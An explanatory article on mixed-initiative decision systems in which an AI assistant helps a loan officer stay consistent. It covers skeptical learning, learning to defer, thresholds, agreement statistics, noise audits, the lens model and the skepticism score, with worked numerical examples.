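# Mixed-initiative decision systems: how a person and an AI assistant share control, and how the assistant keeps the person consistent

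## What these systems are and how they work

A mixed-initiative decision system lets a person and an AI assistant take turns deciding a long series of similar cases. Either may take the lead, question the other's decision or hand a case over. It suits work where one person applies the same standards repeatedly and mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, sentencing or lending. Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that AI mostly aids human decision-makers in such high-stakes fields and does not replace them.

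While the person decides, the assistant helps them stay consistent, which means deciding the same or similar cases in the same way. Consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, a loan officer who turns down every applicant from one district is consistent but may be wrong each time. Once the assistant's predictions match the person's decisions well enough, it may also decide routine cases itself and return doubtful ones to the person. Mazzoni and colleagues distinguish a human-in-command phase, in which the person decides every case, from a machine-in-command phase, in which the machine decides most cases.

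### One loan application, from decision to update

One example is a loan officer who approves or rejects applications at a bank. Each application is a case, and the bank's software describes it by its features: the applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments and the amount requested. The officer gives the case a label, here "approve" or "reject". The assistant contains a model, a program that takes in the features of a case and returns a label. A training procedure feeds the model past cases with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

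A new applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,500 of that on existing debts, changed jobs in the spring and wants to borrow $20,000. The officer rejects the application. The model doesn't use her answer and predicts "approve" with a probability of 0.85, so the two labels conflict.

When the two labels differ, the program computes a skepticism score, which compares the model's confidence in its own label with its confidence in hers. If the score passes a set limit, the program shows her the case again, suggests "approve", and explains that in the past two months she approved nine applicants with similar incomes and debts, two of whom had also just changed jobs. She can ask for more detail, such as those past cases or the rule the model applied. If she accepts the suggestion, "approve" becomes the final label; if she declines, her rejection stands. Her rejection would also have stood, without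 any question, if the labels had agreed or the score had been low. After the label is final, the program stores the case with it and updates the model. In this method, called skeptical learning, a model learns from a person's decisions and the program asks them to reconsider any that the model gives reason to doubt.

The officer records her own judgement before she sees the program's prediction, so the program can compare the two. Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this a sequential arrangement. In a concurrent arrangement, the advice appears together with the problem.

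When the program updates the model, it treats the officer's final label as the correct answer, although nobody knows yet whether the applicant would have repaid. The model therefore learns to predict the officer's decisions, including her mistakes. Some of those decisions rest on information that the model's features don't record. Suppose she kept her rejection because the employer's letter looked forged. The model is then trained on an ordinary-looking application labeled "reject", and becomes more likely to predict rejection for similar applications.

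### Confidence, thresholds and incremental learning

The 0.85 in the example is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to a label. With two possible labels, the remaining 0.15 belongs to "reject". Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches observed frequencies. Out of 100 applications that the model labels "approve" with 0.85 confidence, about 85 should end up with that label.

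*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, separates ambiguous cases from novel ones. A model can be unreliable on both, but for different reasons. An ambiguous application lies close to the line between the labels, so the model gives each a probability near one half. A novel application looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because it comes from the first applicant whose whole income arrives in a single fishing season. The model's confidence can be badly misleading on novel cases, because an ordinary model has to pick one of its labels for every case and may give a high probability to what is only a guess.

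For this reason, Mazzoni and colleagues distinguish the probability of a prediction from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data. This uncertainty should shrink as examples accumulate, provided that the labels are consistent. Few models provide a direct measure of it, so the skepticism score also uses the past record of both the model and the person.

A threshold is the cut-off that turns a confidence score into an action. In the machine-in-command phase, a bank might set it at 0.9, so the machine decides an application at 0.93 and calls the officer for one at 0.85. A single threshold works if a given score corresponds to the same accuracy for every kind of case. If the model is much less accurate on, say, self-employed applicants, the builder can give that group its own threshold.

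Incremental learning updates a model after each new case or small batch of cases, whereas most models learn once from a fixed collection and don't change until someone retrains them. A correction the officer makes can therefore affect a prediction minutes later. The model can start from a small set of old decisions and adapt if her standards change, but a careless decision can affect its predictions just as quickly.

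### Where mixed initiative comes from

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* addressed a dispute among interface designers over whether to build software agents that sense what a user is doing and act on their behalf, or better tools for users to work with directly. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed combining the two, on the assumption that people and automated services can often work together towards the user's goal. Under his twelve principles, a system should, among other things, allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh how disruptive an interruption would be, ask a question when the answer would settle a key doubt, make its wrong guesses easy to dismiss, and keep learning by observing the user.

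His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Its first training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After that, it learned from the user's behaviour by storing a message as relevant if they turned to the calendar soon after reading it.

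The choice among those options follows from expected utility, the average value of an action weighted by the chances of each outcome. Horvitz assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of acting or not acting with the user wanting or not wanting the service. Let *b* be the value gained by acting when the user wants it, and *c* the value lost by acting when they do not. Acting and waiting are equally good at the probability

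p* = c / (c + b)

and above p* the program should act. Suppose that a wanted appointment is worth 1 if it appears and 0.4 if it does not, while a user who wants no appointment values being left alone at 1 and an intruding calendar at 0.1. Then *b* is 0.6, *c* is 0.9 and p* is 0.6.

The assistant can also ask the user first, which adds a third option to the calculation. A question is less disruptive than an unwanted calendar and slightly less useful than a wanted one. If asking has a value of 0.85 when the user wants the service and 0.7 when the user does not, the best policy is to do nothing when the probability that the user wants it is below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. These thresholds depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, because an unwanted action is then more disruptive. It falls when the user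 is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the assistant doesn't help.

The loan officer's program can likewise record her label without comment, question it, or decide the case itself.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) quotes a stricter definition used in robotics. Humans and robots "opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative" during a mission, and initiative is mixed only if each member is "authorized to intervene and seize control". Operators in the study drive a remote robot with a joystick or by clicking a destination on a map and letting the robot find its way. Only the operator may switch between these two modes under human-initiative control, while the robot's software may also switch under mixed-initiative control.

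*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines mixed initiative as an arrangement in which either side can start an action and control moves with context and capability instead of being assigned beforehand. A program that could only question the loan officer would fail the robotics test because it could never take over a decision. It would still show initiative in Horvitz's sense, since it starts the exchange unprompted.

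In plain recommendation, which Gomez and colleagues call AI-advised decision making, the AI system provides a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. At a bank, such a system would print "approve, 85%" beside every application and record whatever the officer chose. It would not flag decisions that depart from her usual practice, and control would never shift between her and the system. Full automation removes the officer, so the system has no one to return doubtful cases to.

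Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI agents that act unprompted, describe mixed-initiative systems as focused mainly on who should act, when and how strongly. They note that such systems regulate moves within an already defined task and rarely re-examine its definition. The loan program can check whether a rejection fits the officer's past decisions, but nothing in its design would lead it to check whether the application form leaves out something important, such as the cost of childcare.

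### Skeptical learning and learning to defer

These systems combine two lines of research. In skeptical learning, the person leads and the machine helps them stay consistent. Learning to defer gives the lead to the machine, which developers train to decide some cases itself and pass the others to a person.

The survey by Punzi and colleagues, which appeared in revised form in 2026 as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, gives both a place in a wider classification. It sorts systems by how closely they integrate the person and the machine:

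- Under human oversight, the machine predicts and the person accepts or overrules the prediction.
- Under learning to abstain, a routing rule sends each case either to the machine or to the person, and whoever receives it decides alone.
- Under learning together, the two exchange reasons and corrections, and the machine changes as a result.

Learning to defer is a form of learning to abstain, and Mazzoni and colleagues place skeptical learning under learning together. Skeptical learning reverses human oversight because the machine checks the person, as early expert critiquing programs checked doctors' plans. The 2026 survey also divides learning-together systems by who is in control. In some, the machine is in charge and uses people mainly to label its training data. In others, the person makes the decisions and remains accountable for them, while the machine offers suggestions. The loan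 officer's human-in-command phase is of the second type.

Learning to defer grew out of a simpler idea, learning to reject, in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for declining, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 0.2. This rule doesn't account for who receives the declined cases or how well they handle them, and a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the officer.

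Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with an estimate of the person's own errors. Training minimises the total cost over all cases, counting the machine's cost where the machine decides and the person's cost where it defers:

total cost = machine's cost on the cases it keeps + person's cost on the cases it passes on

If we ignore the cost of the officer's time, the two kinds of model can treat the same application differently. When the machine has a 30% chance of error and the officer 40%, a model that learned to reject passes the application to the officer because 30% exceeds its 20% threshold. A model that learned to defer decides the application itself because the officer is more likely to be wrong. When the machine's chance of error is 15% and the officer's is 5%, the rejecting model decides because 15% is below its threshold, while the deferring model passes the application to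 the officer.

This precision requires a lot of data. The training set needs the correct answer for every case and also the person's own answer, ideally from the same person who will later receive the deferred cases. Lending makes that awkward, because the correct answer may take years to appear, and for a rejected applicant the bank never learns whether the loan would have been repaid. Skeptical learning avoids the difficulty by taking the officer's final word as correct. The main differences, as Mazzoni and colleagues draw them, are these:

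| | Skeptical learning | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides by default | The person | The machine |
| When the other side comes in | The machine doubts the person's label | The machine expects the person to do better |
| What counts as correct in training | The person's final decision | A separate record of right answers |
| When the model changes | After every decision | Only when developers retrain it |
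| View of the person | A reliable expert who sometimes slips | Better than the machine at some cases, worse at others |

The last row creates a tension for any system that combines both methods, such as Bridget, proposed by Mazzoni and colleagues. A model that has learned to imitate the officer is well suited to catching her lapses and to handling routine work for her. But learning to defer helps most when the machine and the officer fail on different cases, and a model that imitates her faithfully tends to fail on the same cases she does.

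### Language models in the machine's role

Research on both methods mostly assumes a classifier, a model that chooses among a few fixed labels. Assistants built on large language models, which take in and produce ordinary text, now fill the same role in many settings. Punzi and colleagues give the example of programming, where the assistant proposes code for the developer to review, asks for clarification when a task is ambiguous, and revises its proposals as the developer corrects them.

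*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the conversation itself in an experimental chat system. The assistant can suggest splitting off a side topic or returning to the main one, but the change takes effect only if the user approves. The user's choice to accept, reject or ignore a suggestion shows where their view of the work differs from the assistant's, much as the loan officer's answers do.

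At the bank, a language model could read the employer's letter, which the list of features leaves out, and could put an objection into plain words. It is less suited to the rest of the cycle. According to the 2026 survey, users of closed commercial models typically cannot get reliable numerical confidence scores, and a threshold needs such a score. Corrections made during a session also do not normally change the model's internal parameters immediately. Examples in the prompt can steer the answers, but they do not permanently change the model, and the result can depend on which examples are used and in what order.

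A builder can work around this by storing the officer's decisions outside the language model and supplying the relevant ones with each new application. Alternatively, a small incremental classifier can produce the predictions and confidence scores, while the language model reads documents and explains the disagreement.

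## Choosing and measuring the consistency to protect

A program can flag a departure only if its builder has decided what the loan officer's decisions should be consistent with. There are four candidates:

- Repeatability means that the officer gives the same file the same label every time she sees it.
- Like treatment means that she gives the same label to applicants who resemble each other.
- Adherence to policy means that each decision follows from the way she usually weighs income, debts and the other features.
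- Agreement with others means that her label matches what her colleagues would give, or what the bank's written rules require.

### Where the four standards conflict

Suppose the bank's guidelines call for rejection when debt payments exceed 40% of income. The officer usually accepts up to 45% for applicants with at least five years in the same job. An applicant at 43% with eight years in his job should get the loan under her policy but not under the guidelines.

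One busy afternoon in January, she overlooks the eight years and rejects him. He applies again in June with the same figures. For repeatability she would have to reject him again, but under her policy she should approve him. A program that held her to the January answer would therefore preserve a mistake.

Treating similar applicants alike conflicts with any cut-off. Applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% are nearly identical, yet the guidelines put them on opposite sides of the line. Dropping the guidelines doesn't help much. If applicants half a point apart must always get the same label, then an applicant at 10% must get the same label as one at 80%, because a chain of half-point steps connects them. As long as applicants fill the range in between, an officer who approves some applicants and rejects others will give different labels to some who are within half a point of each other.

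Skeptical learning protects adherence to policy by default, because the model learns from the officer's labels. The bank may care more about agreement between officers, since applicants don't choose who reads their file. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a financial firm whose longtime customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. Giving each employee an assistant trained on that employee's decisions would not have prevented the mismatch.

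### The same file twice: raw agreement and kappa

Repeatability is the easiest standard to measure, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The bank shows the officer 100 old files a second time, some weeks later and mixed in with new ones so that she doesn't recognise them. Suppose the results are these:

| | Approved the second time | Rejected the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the first time | 40 | 10 |
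| Rejected the first time | 10 | 40 |

Raw agreement is the share of files with the same label both times, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Some of that would occur even if she tossed a coin. Cohen's kappa removes the part expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

She approved half the files on each occasion. If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, she would be expected to approve 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the files both times and reject another 0.25 both times, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With only 100 files, the standard error is about 0.08, so her true kappa could plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.76.

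Raw agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions when one label is rare. Suppose another officer approves 85 files both times, rejects 5 both times and switches 5 each way. Her raw agreement is higher, at 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. She approved five of the ten applicants she had rejected the first time. This inconsistency matters a great deal to those applicants but has little effect on her raw agreement.

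In *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training AI models to train other models, two reviewers checked each of 400 records of decisions and nearly always accepted that the record identified a genuine decision. They agreed on 99.5% of the records, with a kappa of 0.831. With so few rejections, a handful of records determines how far kappa falls below 1, so a builder should report the full table of counts alongside either number.

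Professionals often judge the same case differently when they see it twice. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

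### Similar files: counting split pairs

To measure whether the officer treats similar applicants alike, the builder first chooses a distance between applicants, for example a weighted sum of the differences in income, debt and years in the job. The builder then calculates the share of close pairs that the officer decided differently. Frank, an experimental decision-support system, checks fairness by counting unfair pairs.

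Suppose her last 1,000 applications contain 400 close pairs and she split 60 of them, or 15%. Whether this is good depends on her approval rate, just as with kappa. If she approves half of all applicants, she would split about 50% of randomly chosen pairs, so 15% shows real consistency. If she approves 90%, she would split only 18% of random pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so 15% is hardly better than chance.

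The result also depends on how the distance between applicants is defined. Two applicants with equal incomes and debts but different job histories are close only if job changes count for little. Taking the weights from the officer's own past decisions would make the measure mostly repeat the test of her policy. It is safer to have the bank's credit staff agree on which differences should matter before anyone looks at the results, and to report the share at several distances.

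### Colleagues and written rules: noise audits

Kappa can compare two officers reading the same files as well as one officer on two days. When the decision is an amount, Kahneman and colleagues use a noise index, which is the difference between two people's answers divided by the average of those answers. If one officer would lend $16,000 and another $24,000, the difference is $8,000, the average is $20,000 and the index is 40%. The index for a case is the average over all pairs of employees.

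They measured it in two financial services organisations. Managers wrote realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. Everyone worked on the same day to prevent leaks, and nobody knew the study concerned reliability. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The index averaged 48% among about 70 professionals in one organisation and 60% among about 50 in the other. Experience made little difference. Among people with five or more years in the job, the figures were 46% and 62%.

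Other audits found gaps of similar size. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes one in which 50 specialists who insure financial firms against fraud priced cases like those they see every day. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives figures for an insurance company from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters settling identical claims. When 828 senior executives were asked how much expert judgements vary, their median guess was 10%. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence in a study of criminal judges was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

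These percentages don't carry over directly to decisions to approve or reject. Two officers who price an applicant's risk quite differently may still both approve her if she easily meets the approval threshold. Disagreement about whether to approve concentrates among borderline applicants, so an audit made up mostly of easy files will miss it.

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* divides noise into three kinds. Level noise is a difference in average strictness, as when one loan officer approves more loans than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when one officer worries about job changes and another about missed payments. Occasion noise is one person judging the same case differently at different times. An assistant trained on a single officer's decisions can reduce only occasion noise. If ten officers each get their own assistant, the bank may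 end up with ten consistent standards that still differ from each other.

People and language models can disagree widely even when they apply the same written rules. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on whether language models can tell what an automated checker is able to verify, describes how psychiatrists tried to reduce disagreement by turning their diagnostic criteria into explicit decision rules and structured interviews. In field trials of the resulting manual, the DSM-5, kappa was still only 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three. The paper also compared four language models. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on material with clear answers, but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. A bank that uses a language model to apply its lending rules should therefore check whether a second model applies them the same way.

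### The officer's own policy: the lens model

A builder has to infer an officer's policy from her decisions, because asking her about it is unreliable. Kahneman and colleagues note that professionals often deviate from rules they claim to follow. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) had a language model predict people's answers to 17 multiple-choice questions from interview transcripts. The model got 453 of 782 answers wrong, and the paper concludes that interviews elicit traits and not decision policies.

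Psychologists have done this since the 1960s with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The officer cannot see whether an applicant will repay. She sees only features, which psychologists call cues, and the cues act as a lens between her judgement and the outcome. One linear formula, a weighted sum of the cues, predicts her judgements. Another predicts the outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation combines the two:

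accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. The equation is easiest to apply if the officer gives each applicant a score, say from 1 to 10, instead of only a label.

- Accuracy is the correlation between her scores and the actual outcomes.
- Re is environmental predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them. It limits what anyone can achieve with a weighted sum of these cues.
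- Rs is her consistency, the correlation between her scores and the linear formula that best predicts them.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if she weighs the cues much as the outcomes require.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the part of her scores and the part of the outcomes that the formulas miss. It is above zero if she knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out.
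- The square roots give the relative size of those leftovers. They shrink to zero as Re or Rs approaches 1.

Take C = 0 and Re = 0.8. Accuracy is then G × 0.8 × Rs, and the benefit of perfect consistency depends on G:

| Matching (G) | Accuracy at Rs = 0.7 | Accuracy at Rs = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| −0.3 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

An officer with a sound policy gains 0.22 from becoming perfectly consistent, while one whose weights have little to do with repayment gains 0.05. In the last row, the officer tends to favour the wrong applicants, and consistency makes her decisions worse because, without her occasional lapses, she rejects some good applicants she would have approved.

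The bank can calculate Rs from the officer's decisions alone, whereas G, Re and C require repayment outcomes, which arrive late or not at all. A builder could therefore make an assistant that raises Rs without anyone knowing G. Before launch, the builder should at least estimate G on old loans that have ended, though these cover only approved applicants.

Rs can be low even when the officer is consistent. She tolerates higher debt only after five years in a job, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce a rule that combines two cues in this way. She could apply the rule perfectly and still have an Rs well below 1. The test with repeated files can distinguish this case from erratic scoring. If her scores repeat almost exactly but Rs is low, the formula is missing part of her rule, or she is using information outside the form.

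### Models that outperform the people they copy

If inconsistency only adds error, a formula that copies a person's policy without the lapses should be more accurate than the person. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a formula bootstrapping. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested bootstrapping on 861 psychiatric patients whom clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient on an 11-step scale, using only the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality test. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

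The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it modeled for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%). The margin was small. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. The lens model explains the difference. The typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and Re was 0.46. Perfect consistency raised the correlation by 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07. Replacing the psychologist with a linear formula also lowered it by about 0.05, because the formula couldn't express some of the psychologist's valid knowledge.

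Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the cases, about 86 patients. When he tested them on the rest, they still outperformed the psychologists they modelled 72% of the time. But the average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling that average didn't improve it. Where several officers can read a difficult application independently, pooling their answers may improve decisions more than making one officer consistent.

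Goldberg also found no relationship between the psychologists' consistency and their accuracy. A bank therefore can't assume that the officer with the highest Rs is its best and train everyone's assistant on her decisions.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. Mean accuracy was 0.55, mean G was 0.81 and mean Rs was 0.80. The models would have reached a mean accuracy of 0.64. Four-fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, often with only two or three cues, which probably inflates the accuracy of both people and models. The version published in 2008 under the same title covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

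The gain is smaller and less certain for experienced professionals. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback, on the grounds that decision-makers outside the laboratory rarely get any. Models did better than people in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the tasks raised the overall estimate to 0.23, so the uncorrected averages may be too low.

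#### What the models add

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, questioned whether these formulas work because they capture a person's expertise. If they do, a formula with the judge's weights should outperform one with arbitrary weights. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had built 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, choosing the size of every weight at random and fixing only its direction, so that a better test score always counted in a candidate's favour. They also tried giving all cues equal weight. The average correlations with the outcome were these:

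| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

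Equal weights did better than the model of the judge on all five tasks, and random weights did about as well or better on four. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing the right cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same cues produce similar rankings. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated.

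This weakens the case for protecting one officer's particular weights. A builder can check by comparing the trained model with an equal-weight formula on past loans with known outcomes. If the equal-weight formula predicts repayment just as well, her personal policy isn't adding much, and the bank could hold all its officers to the simpler formula, which would also make them agree more with each other.

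The study closest to the running example gave mixed results. As Dawes reports, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models of the officers classified 72% correctly, a rare case of such models doing worse than the people they copy. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, because several had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the models. After that, 72% of the models did better than the officers they copied. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

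All these comparisons replace the person with the model. An assistant that only questions her can capture at most part of the gain, and only if she changes the right decisions. It also does not correct a bad policy. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their decisions will weigh it wrongly too. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar limit when people were learning a task. Feedback about how the cues related to the outcome improved their performance, but feedback about the weights they were using did not. A program that tells the officer only how she usually decides gives her feedback about her own weights.

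### Lapse, change of mind or missing information

When the officer departs from her usual policy, the program detects only a gap between her label and the prediction. She may have been careless, she may have changed her standards (a form of drift), or she may know something the features don't record, such as the suspicious employer's letter.

A fingerprint analyst is noisy if she calls the same print a match one day and inconclusive another, with nothing but the print to go on, according to a Social Science Space article on noise research. Changing her mind because she has received extra information is different. The article adds that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, only in a set of them. An assistant still has to question single judgements, so its objection can only give the person a reason to look again.

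Further evidence usually separates the three explanations:

| | Lapse | Change of mind | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the complete file again weeks later, with no suggestion | She returns to her usual label | She gives the new label | She repeats the unusual label |
| She decides later applications with similar features | She follows her old pattern | She follows the new pattern | She follows her old pattern unless the same fact recurs |
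| What the builder should do | Let her correct the stored label | Give recent decisions more weight | Add the fact as a feature, or keep the case out of training |

The second reading must use the complete file, including letters and notes. If the officer sees only the row of features that the model uses, she will miss the forged letter, and her sound decision will look like a lapse. Conversely, an error can look like private knowledge if an officer repeats it because she always misreads the same badly designed field on the form.

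A change of mind is easiest to detect by comparing decisions from different periods. Suppose that a large local employer closes in April and the officer becomes stricter with anyone who has just changed jobs. A single formula fitted to her decisions from January through June might give an Rs of 0.70, which suggests carelessness. Separate formulas for the months before and after the closure might each give 0.88. In that case she applied two policies, each consistently, and a program that kept holding her to the first would flag a deliberate adjustment as an inconsistency.

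Missing information deserves more weight as an explanation for departures from the model when the person is experienced. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when people had to find or infer the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenters supplied them (0.03). They took this to mean that people were using information the investigators had left out of their formulas. Loan officers who interview applicants and read their documents resemble the people who found their own cues, and some of their departures from the model will be better than its predictions.

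### Why to measure before any suggestion appears

All four measures are meaningless if they use decisions that the assistant has influenced. Suppose the officer labels 200 applications and her first answers match the model's predictions on 160, or 80%. The assistant questions the other 40, and she changes 30 of them to match. Her final labels now match on 190, or 95%. Someone who looked only at the final labels would conclude that she had become much more consistent, even though her unaided decisions had not changed.

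The inflation in this figure then compounds, because the 30 revised labels enter the training data as her own decisions, and each one raises the model's empirical accuracy, the share of its past proposals that became final. Whether she was right to give way is a question about reliance, which agreement does not measure.

People influence each other in the same way. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony says that colleagues who write down their inflation forecasts separately produce widely different numbers. If the boss speaks first, the others move towards her answer and hold back part of their disagreement. Kahneman adds that a case conference could reveal how much a team disagrees, but only if all the members judge the material independently before they meet.

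In the sequential arrangement, the officer records her label before the program responds, so the suggestion on that case can't influence her, but the hundreds she has seen before still can. After a few months she may know which decisions the program tends to flag and decide accordingly, either because she has learned from it or because she wants to avoid the interruption. The builder therefore needs a baseline from before the launch, consisting of repeated files, files that several officers have read independently, and enough ordinary decisions to estimate Rs. After the launch, the program should give no response on a random sample of applications, so that the bank can compare her unaided decisions with the baseline. Files for later repeat tests should come from the same sample, because an officer who once saw "approve" suggested may remember the suggestion rather than her own first answer.

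## Deciding when to question a person's decision

In skeptical learning, the program decides case by case which disagreements with the loan officer to raise. It has to raise some so that her lapses don't go unchallenged, but raising all of them would waste her time and might talk her out of sound decisions.

### The first version

The method comes from research on phone assistants that use sensor readings to work out where the user is. These assistants need the user to label some of the readings, and people often label them carelessly. Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, asked students to report their behaviour through an app and checked the answers against all the information the system already had. When an answer conflicted with that information, the system asked the student again, whereas most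 methods for handling wrong labels either tolerate or discard them.

Zhang, Zeni and colleagues (2022), in *Skeptical Learning*, describe the algorithm in its final form. It runs in three stages:

1. In the training stage, the program asks for a label for every reading, accepts every answer and trains the model on it.
2. In the refinement stage, it still asks for every label but compares each answer with the model's prediction and may challenge it.
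3. In the last stage, the model labels most readings itself. The program asks the user only when the model's confidence is low, and may challenge the answer.

The program keeps a record of how often the model has been right about each label, and a similar record for the user. The model's record starts at 0 and the user's at 1, so the user has the benefit of the doubt. When two labels clash, the program challenges the user if

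model's confidence × model's record > θ × user's record

where θ is a threshold that Zhang and colleagues set at 0.2. The first stage ends once the left side is large enough for a challenge on more than a fifth of the readings so far.

A challenged user can also give a third label. The program treats the answer as final because the method assumes that users cooperate and make mistakes mainly through inattention. The program then updates both records and, if the answer contradicts the prediction, retrains the model.

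For two weeks, 72 students at the University of Trento carried phones that recorded sensor data, and in the first week they answered questions every half hour. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with locations worked out from maps, night-time positions and Google data. The students made far more mistakes than the researchers expected. Only 21.6% mislabeled 10% or less of their readings, and 27.0% mislabeled at least a quarter.

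Challenging the students' labels improved the model's predictions, most of all for the least reliable group, where it raised the F1 score by 0.20 over a program that never challenged. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds.) The program made 13% to 23% as many challenges as one that challenged every answer. Discarding the conflicting labels gave the worst results in every group.

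These gains are probably overestimated, because the researchers assumed that every challenged student would reply with the correct label. They ran the algorithm on recorded data, so they couldn't actually challenge the students.

### The skepticism score

Later systems subtract one side from the other instead of comparing them through θ. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, define the skepticism score as

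score = confidence in the model's label × model's empirical accuracy on that label − confidence in the person's label × person's empirical accuracy on that label

Both confidences come from the model. The model's empirical accuracy for "approve" is the fraction of its "approve" predictions that became the final label. The model and the officer each have a separate empirical accuracy for each label, so a program with two labels keeps four values.

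Suppose that the officer rejects an application to which the model gives an 0.8 probability of "approve" and 0.2 of "reject". The model has predicted "approve" 500 times, and 450 of those became final, so its empirical accuracy is 0.9. The officer's first answer has been "reject" 200 times, and it stood 140 times, which gives 0.7. The score is

0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.72 − 0.14 = 0.58

If the threshold is 0.3, the program questions her. On the first day, it would not have questioned her over the same disagreement, because the model's empirical accuracy starts at 0 and the officer's at 1, so the score would have been 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2.

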